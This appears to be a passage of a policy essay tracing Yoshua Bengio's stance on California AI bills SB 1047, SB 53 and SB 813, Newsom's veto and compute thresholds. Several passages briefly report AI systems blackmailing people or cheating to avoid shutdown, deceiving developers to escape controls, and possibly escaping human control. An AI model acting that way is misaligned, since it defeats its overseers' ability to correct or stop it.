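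Bengio's *Fortune* op-ed focused on who should decide whether to release highly capable models. He wanted a democratic process to weigh the risks and benefits, so that the decision would not fall to "whichever AI company is most reckless or overconfident". SB 1047 would have achieved only part of this. Elected legislators would have set the standard, and the board that approved changes to the computing thresholds would have had a seat for the open-source community, but each company would still have decided whether to release its own models.

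### Self-assessment and "homework"

Bengio praised the bill because it relied on developers to assess their own risks. In his next paragraph he wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", and noted that nobody accepts this for medicines, aircraft or food. He then called for a move from voluntary to legal commitments, so he probably meant that companies should not assess themselves without legal consequences, which would not directly contradict his praise for the bill. The comparison with medicines is as awkward here as in the joint letter, because the bill did not require approval before release.

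The bill's audits would have narrowed the gap. An earlier version delayed them until 2028, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final text required them from 2026. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents and reported any failure to comply. Since the developer's duties included reasonable care, a strict auditor could have criticised weak tests or a reckless release. But the company would have hired its own auditor, and a model could have been public for months before the annual audit. To discourage lenient audits, the August amendments called for binding state rules and allowed penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresented important facts.

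The attorney general would have been a more independent check, but the same amendments weakened that office by limiting civil penalties. Brookings judged that this significantly reduced the bill's protection. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction, but Calvin noted that California courts grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury. The bill also no longer named shutdown or deletion among the remedies. Outsiders could still have checked a company's work and sometimes punished the company, so the bill went beyond pure self-assessment.

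### The call for "additional key amendments"

Bengio hoped that "additional key amendments" would address industry's main concerns while preserving the bill's purpose, but he did not say which changes he had in mind. *Fortune* published his article at 7:51 a.m. Eastern time, and the Assembly committee passed the amended bill later that day. Wiener's office had helped with the article, so Bengio may have known about the coming amendments.

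The amendments gave open-source developers some of what he had hoped for. They set the $10 million floor and made clear that a developer who fine-tuned a model would count only its own computing, not that of earlier developers.

Anthropic became more favourable to the bill after it was amended, concluding that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Ng welcomed the new dollar thresholds and the removal of the perjury clause, which he said made the bill "less bad", but he still urged Newsom to reject it.

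## Newsom's veto and the later California bills Bengio backed

Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto the bill, and both sides spent the month trying to persuade him. Around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement supporting the bill, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*. They wrote that the most powerful models might soon make biological weapons and cyberattacks easier, and that companies could feasibly test for these dangers. The signers included Hinton, who had worked at Google, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI. Any current OpenAI employees who signed were contradicting their employer, which opposed the bill.

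A group of academics including Lessig had called the bill a "solid step forward" a week earlier, while admitting that it did not address every risk. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) counted Bengio and Hinton among more than 70 academic researchers who supported the bill. They also listed several unions and more than 180 artists, and reported over 4,000 calls to the governor's office.

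The opposition had more political weight and included Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, and London Breed, the mayor of San Francisco. Brice (2024) reported in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that OpenAI had warned of a patchwork of state laws and of businesses leaving California. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), industry groups argued that developers could hardly work out the "average market price" of computing, on which the $100 million threshold depended. This is a minor difficulty, because the bill asked only for the developer's own reasonable assessment.

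Newsom strongly hinted at his decision at a technology conference in September, where he said the bill would "have a chilling effect on the industry", according to TheWrap's *Newsom Vetoes Artificial Intelligence ‘Safety’ Bill*.

### Newsom's reasons

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) conceded more to the bill's supporters than many of its opponents had. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that developers needed safety protocols. He also accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing, as Bengio and his co-signers had argued in August. He objected to how the bill chose which models to cover and questioned how much evidence supported it.

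Newsom first questioned whether the state should use cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might be "equally or even more dangerous", he wrote, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. In 2023, Bengio had recommended using training compute to identify risky systems, and in *Fortune* he had presented the cost threshold as a protection for small companies. He had not shown that models below the threshold would be safe. A cheap model trained on biological data could in principle help someone design a pathogen, and SB 1047 would not have required its developer to test it.

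Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where people used a system. He wrote that it did not consider whether a model handled sensitive data or critical decisions, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. Bengio's point that nobody can recall a published model answers this well, because a rule about uses may come too late.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes on Substack as thezvi, added that a sufficiently capable general model can quickly be put to almost any use. He also pointed out that the bill did not restrict functions. A shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions would have had no duties under the bill. The model's developer would have had to test it before release, however the developer's customers planned to use it, because the same model might help someone attack a power grid.

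In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that, by the governor's account, the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, because any threshold based on size will probably miss some dangerous models and cover some harmless ones.

Newsom's objections are less convincing as reasons for a veto. If the problem was that the bill left out small models, the remedy was to add them, which would have burdened the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. The veto left both large and small models without new safety rules. That was better than signing the bill only if a false sense of security would have done more harm than the bill's safeguards prevented, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

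Newsom's remaining objection was that the bill was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. The August letter was open to this criticism because the four professors had cited no tests. Wiener called the criticism "patently absurd" because leading AI researchers had helped to write the bill, but their expertise was not itself evidence about AI capabilities.

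A better reply to Newsom is that SB 1047 would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, by making developers test their models and keep records that others could use to repeat the tests. Newsom praised the guidance on national security risks that the federal U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing. The bill would have required developers to consider the institute's guidance and the state to keep its own guidance consistent with it.

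Many supporters did not believe Newsom's explanation. Mowshowitz noted that Newsom had worried about a chilling effect only weeks before he called the bill too narrow, and thought he was more likely motivated by industry lobbying, concern for innovation or presidential ambitions. Aguirre (2024), in *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047*, blamed "furious lobbying" by companies that wanted to answer to no one. Nobody outside the governor's office can establish his motive. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, thought at least some of the veto message was sincere.

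Ball nevertheless disliked the alternative that Newsom seemed to prefer. He feared that rules for each use of AI would overwhelm ordinary businesses with paperwork, and cited businesses seeking California state contracts, which already had to document all their uses of generative AI. SB 1047 would have concentrated its burden on a handful of developers.

Bengio does not appear to have published a reaction to the veto. The sponsors offered him for interviews in their press release but quoted only Wiener and themselves.

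The veto left developers subject to ordinary negligence law. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought SB 1047 would mainly have clarified how to comply with that law. Without the bill, each company would have to guess what a court might demand after something went wrong. They also wanted future bills to keep its "trust but verify" approach, in which companies manage their own risks but have to show how they do so.

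### The compute threshold two years later

Newsom's doubts about computing power look better founded now than they did in 2024. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released that year were trained with no more than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. Some of the models below that line had advanced the frontier. A LessWrong user, backslashN (2026), reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that these figures include reinforcement learning and other training after the main run.

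Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have exceeded the threshold. He also described how a fixed threshold becomes less effective as training methods improve. If the first version of Claude Fable, Anthropic's top model, took 3 × 10^26 operations, and better methods have since tripled what each operation achieves, a developer could now match it with 10^26. Both numbers are his guesses, but the reasoning applies to any fixed threshold.

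SB 1047 would have kept the threshold at 10^26 operations until the end of 2026, so its testing and audit requirements would not have applied to most of that year's Claude models. An Anthropic employee who warned the state about one of those models would still have had whistleblower protection if the company had also trained a covered model.

From 2027, the Government Operations Agency would have reset each year the operation counts used to decide which models the bill covered. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), required the new counts to cover models posing a significant risk of critical harm. It also required the agency to consider how much computing power had been used to train models already identified as dangerous. Newsom wrote that regulation had to keep pace with the technology, but he did not mention the annual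 resets.

The agency could have changed the operation count but could not have lowered the $100 million cost threshold. If better methods and cheaper chips had brought the cost of a dangerous model below $100 million, the law would not have covered it, whatever operation count the agency set.

The Claude figures therefore support Newsom's point that compute is a rough guide to danger, though for a somewhat different reason. He worried about small, specialised models, but the models that fell below the compute threshold were general ones from a leading developer that had learned to train them more efficiently. A law could cover such models by considering the developer's size as well as the model's.

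Developers have also been looking for better measures. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss", which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw several drawbacks. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in ability.

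### The working group and SB 53

When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of researchers to help California develop "workable guardrails". Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. The group released its final report on 17 June 2025. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* quotes its finding that, even since a draft in March, evidence had grown that AI models could help novices make weapons and might escape human control.

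That finding was much closer to the August letter than to the view of the investors who had called such dangers science fiction. The group endorsed no bill but recommended a "trust, but verify" approach, almost the same words Kohler and Klaus had used for SB 1047.

On 9 July Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, his pending bill, which until then had dealt with whistleblowers and CalCompute. The new text required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents. Bengio supported it in a press release from Encode AI (2025), one of the bill's sponsors. He cited recent evidence that the most advanced systems sometimes blackmail people or cheat, either to avoid being shut down or to reach another goal. He said California was "taking a step towards addressing these severe and potentially irreversible harms."

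Bengio was more specific here than he had been in *Fortune*, where he wrote of "foreseeable risks" without describing them. He could now point to the behaviour of existing systems. His praise was also more modest, which suited a bill that did less. In February 2024 he had called SB 1047 "a major step toward" his own recommendations, but he called SB 53 "a step".

The bill was weakened further before it passed. According to the California State Assembly, the July version would have required independent audits from 2030 and allowed the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer. The legislature removed both provisions, and the Assembly recorded that the changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. The final version also dropped the special whistleblower protection for contractors. Bengio's statement is therefore evidence that he supported a somewhat stronger bill than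 the one that became law.

The California Governor's Office (2025) announced on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto, that Newsom had signed SB 53. The enacted text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their assessment results when they release a new model.

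Newsom thus signed a law with the same compute threshold he had criticised a year earlier, and it takes no more account of how people use a model than SB 1047 did. The threshold is also harder to adjust, because only the legislature can change the law's definitions, though a state department will recommend changes each year from 2027. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the operation counts itself. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and require another law.

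This makes it hard to believe that the threshold decided the veto. A more charitable explanation is that Newsom could accept a rough threshold in a law about disclosure but not in one about liability. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* says that SB 53 "does not impose any new liability for harms caused by AI systems".

The Claude figures create the same problem for SB 53 as for SB 1047. Read literally, the law does not require a transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if the developer is large and the model is among the best available. Anthropic may publish one anyway, but Bengio wanted the law to replace that kind of voluntary commitment.

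SB 53 goes further than the vetoed bill in a few respects. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A developer must also report a model that deceives it in order to escape its controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. This requirement relates to Bengio's concern about deception, though the law exempts deception that appears in a test designed to provoke it.

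A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million even if nobody has been hurt. SB 1047's much larger penalties would have applied only to violations that caused harm or imminently threatened public safety.

### SB 813 and voluntary auditing

Three months before he backed SB 53, Bengio had supported a different approach in SB 813, a bill by State Senator Jerry McNerney that would have let private organisations certify AI systems as safe. All four signers of the August letter and 17 other academics and policy experts endorsed the bill in a letter of 17 April 2025, published by Fathom (2025). They called it the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" and argued that government agencies struggle to regulate a technology whose abilities are hard to forecast.

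Under the version they supported, the attorney general would have approved the certifying organisations, which would have set safety standards and withdrawn certificates from systems that failed to meet them. Participation would have been voluntary, but developers who took part would have gained legal protection. If a certified system injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) sets out this presumption in the bill's successive drafts.

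This fitted Bengio's complaint that companies should not grade their own homework, since an outside body would have assessed them. It fitted less well with his call in *Fortune* for a move from voluntary to legal commitments, or with his 2023 request to Congress for liability incentives. SB 813 was voluntary, and it would have made certified developers harder to sue. The letter's defence was that this legal protection would encourage companies to join. That might have worked if the standards were strict, but a lenient certifier could have granted the protection while requiring little of developers.

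Over the next 16 months, the drafters dropped the bill's presumption of reasonable care and moved the work from the attorney general to a new state commission. As late as mid-2026, the planned commission was to write minimum standards and more demanding safety standards, according to the California State Assembly. The final version dropped the commission too. The Senate approved it 37 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

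The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with recognised expertise in assessing AI risks. These auditors may take payment from the companies they assess, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire an auditor. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

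Senator Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* presents the law as carrying out one of the working group's main recommendations. The law and SB 53 together cover much of what SB 1047 would have covered, but they impose far fewer obligations.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | SB 813, signed 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Developers had to test for critical harm before release | Large developers must publish their approach to assessing risk, follow it and summarise the results | No requirement |
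| Audits | Yearly independent audit from 2026 | No requirement, but large developers must disclose how far outsiders took part in assessments | Voluntary, by auditors the state recognises |
| Shutdown | Developers had to be able to shut down all copies they controlled | No requirement | No requirement |
| Liability | State could sue for damages, injunctions and penalties tied to training cost | Penalties up to $1 million per violation; no new liability for harm | None solely for missing a standard; an audit can serve as evidence |
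| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | No provision |

The evidence for Bengio's support of SB 813 is the April letter, which concerned an early version of the bill with certificates, safety standards and legal protection for developers. The law Newsom signed has no certification scheme for AI systems and no such protection, so Bengio's endorsement does not necessarily extend to it.
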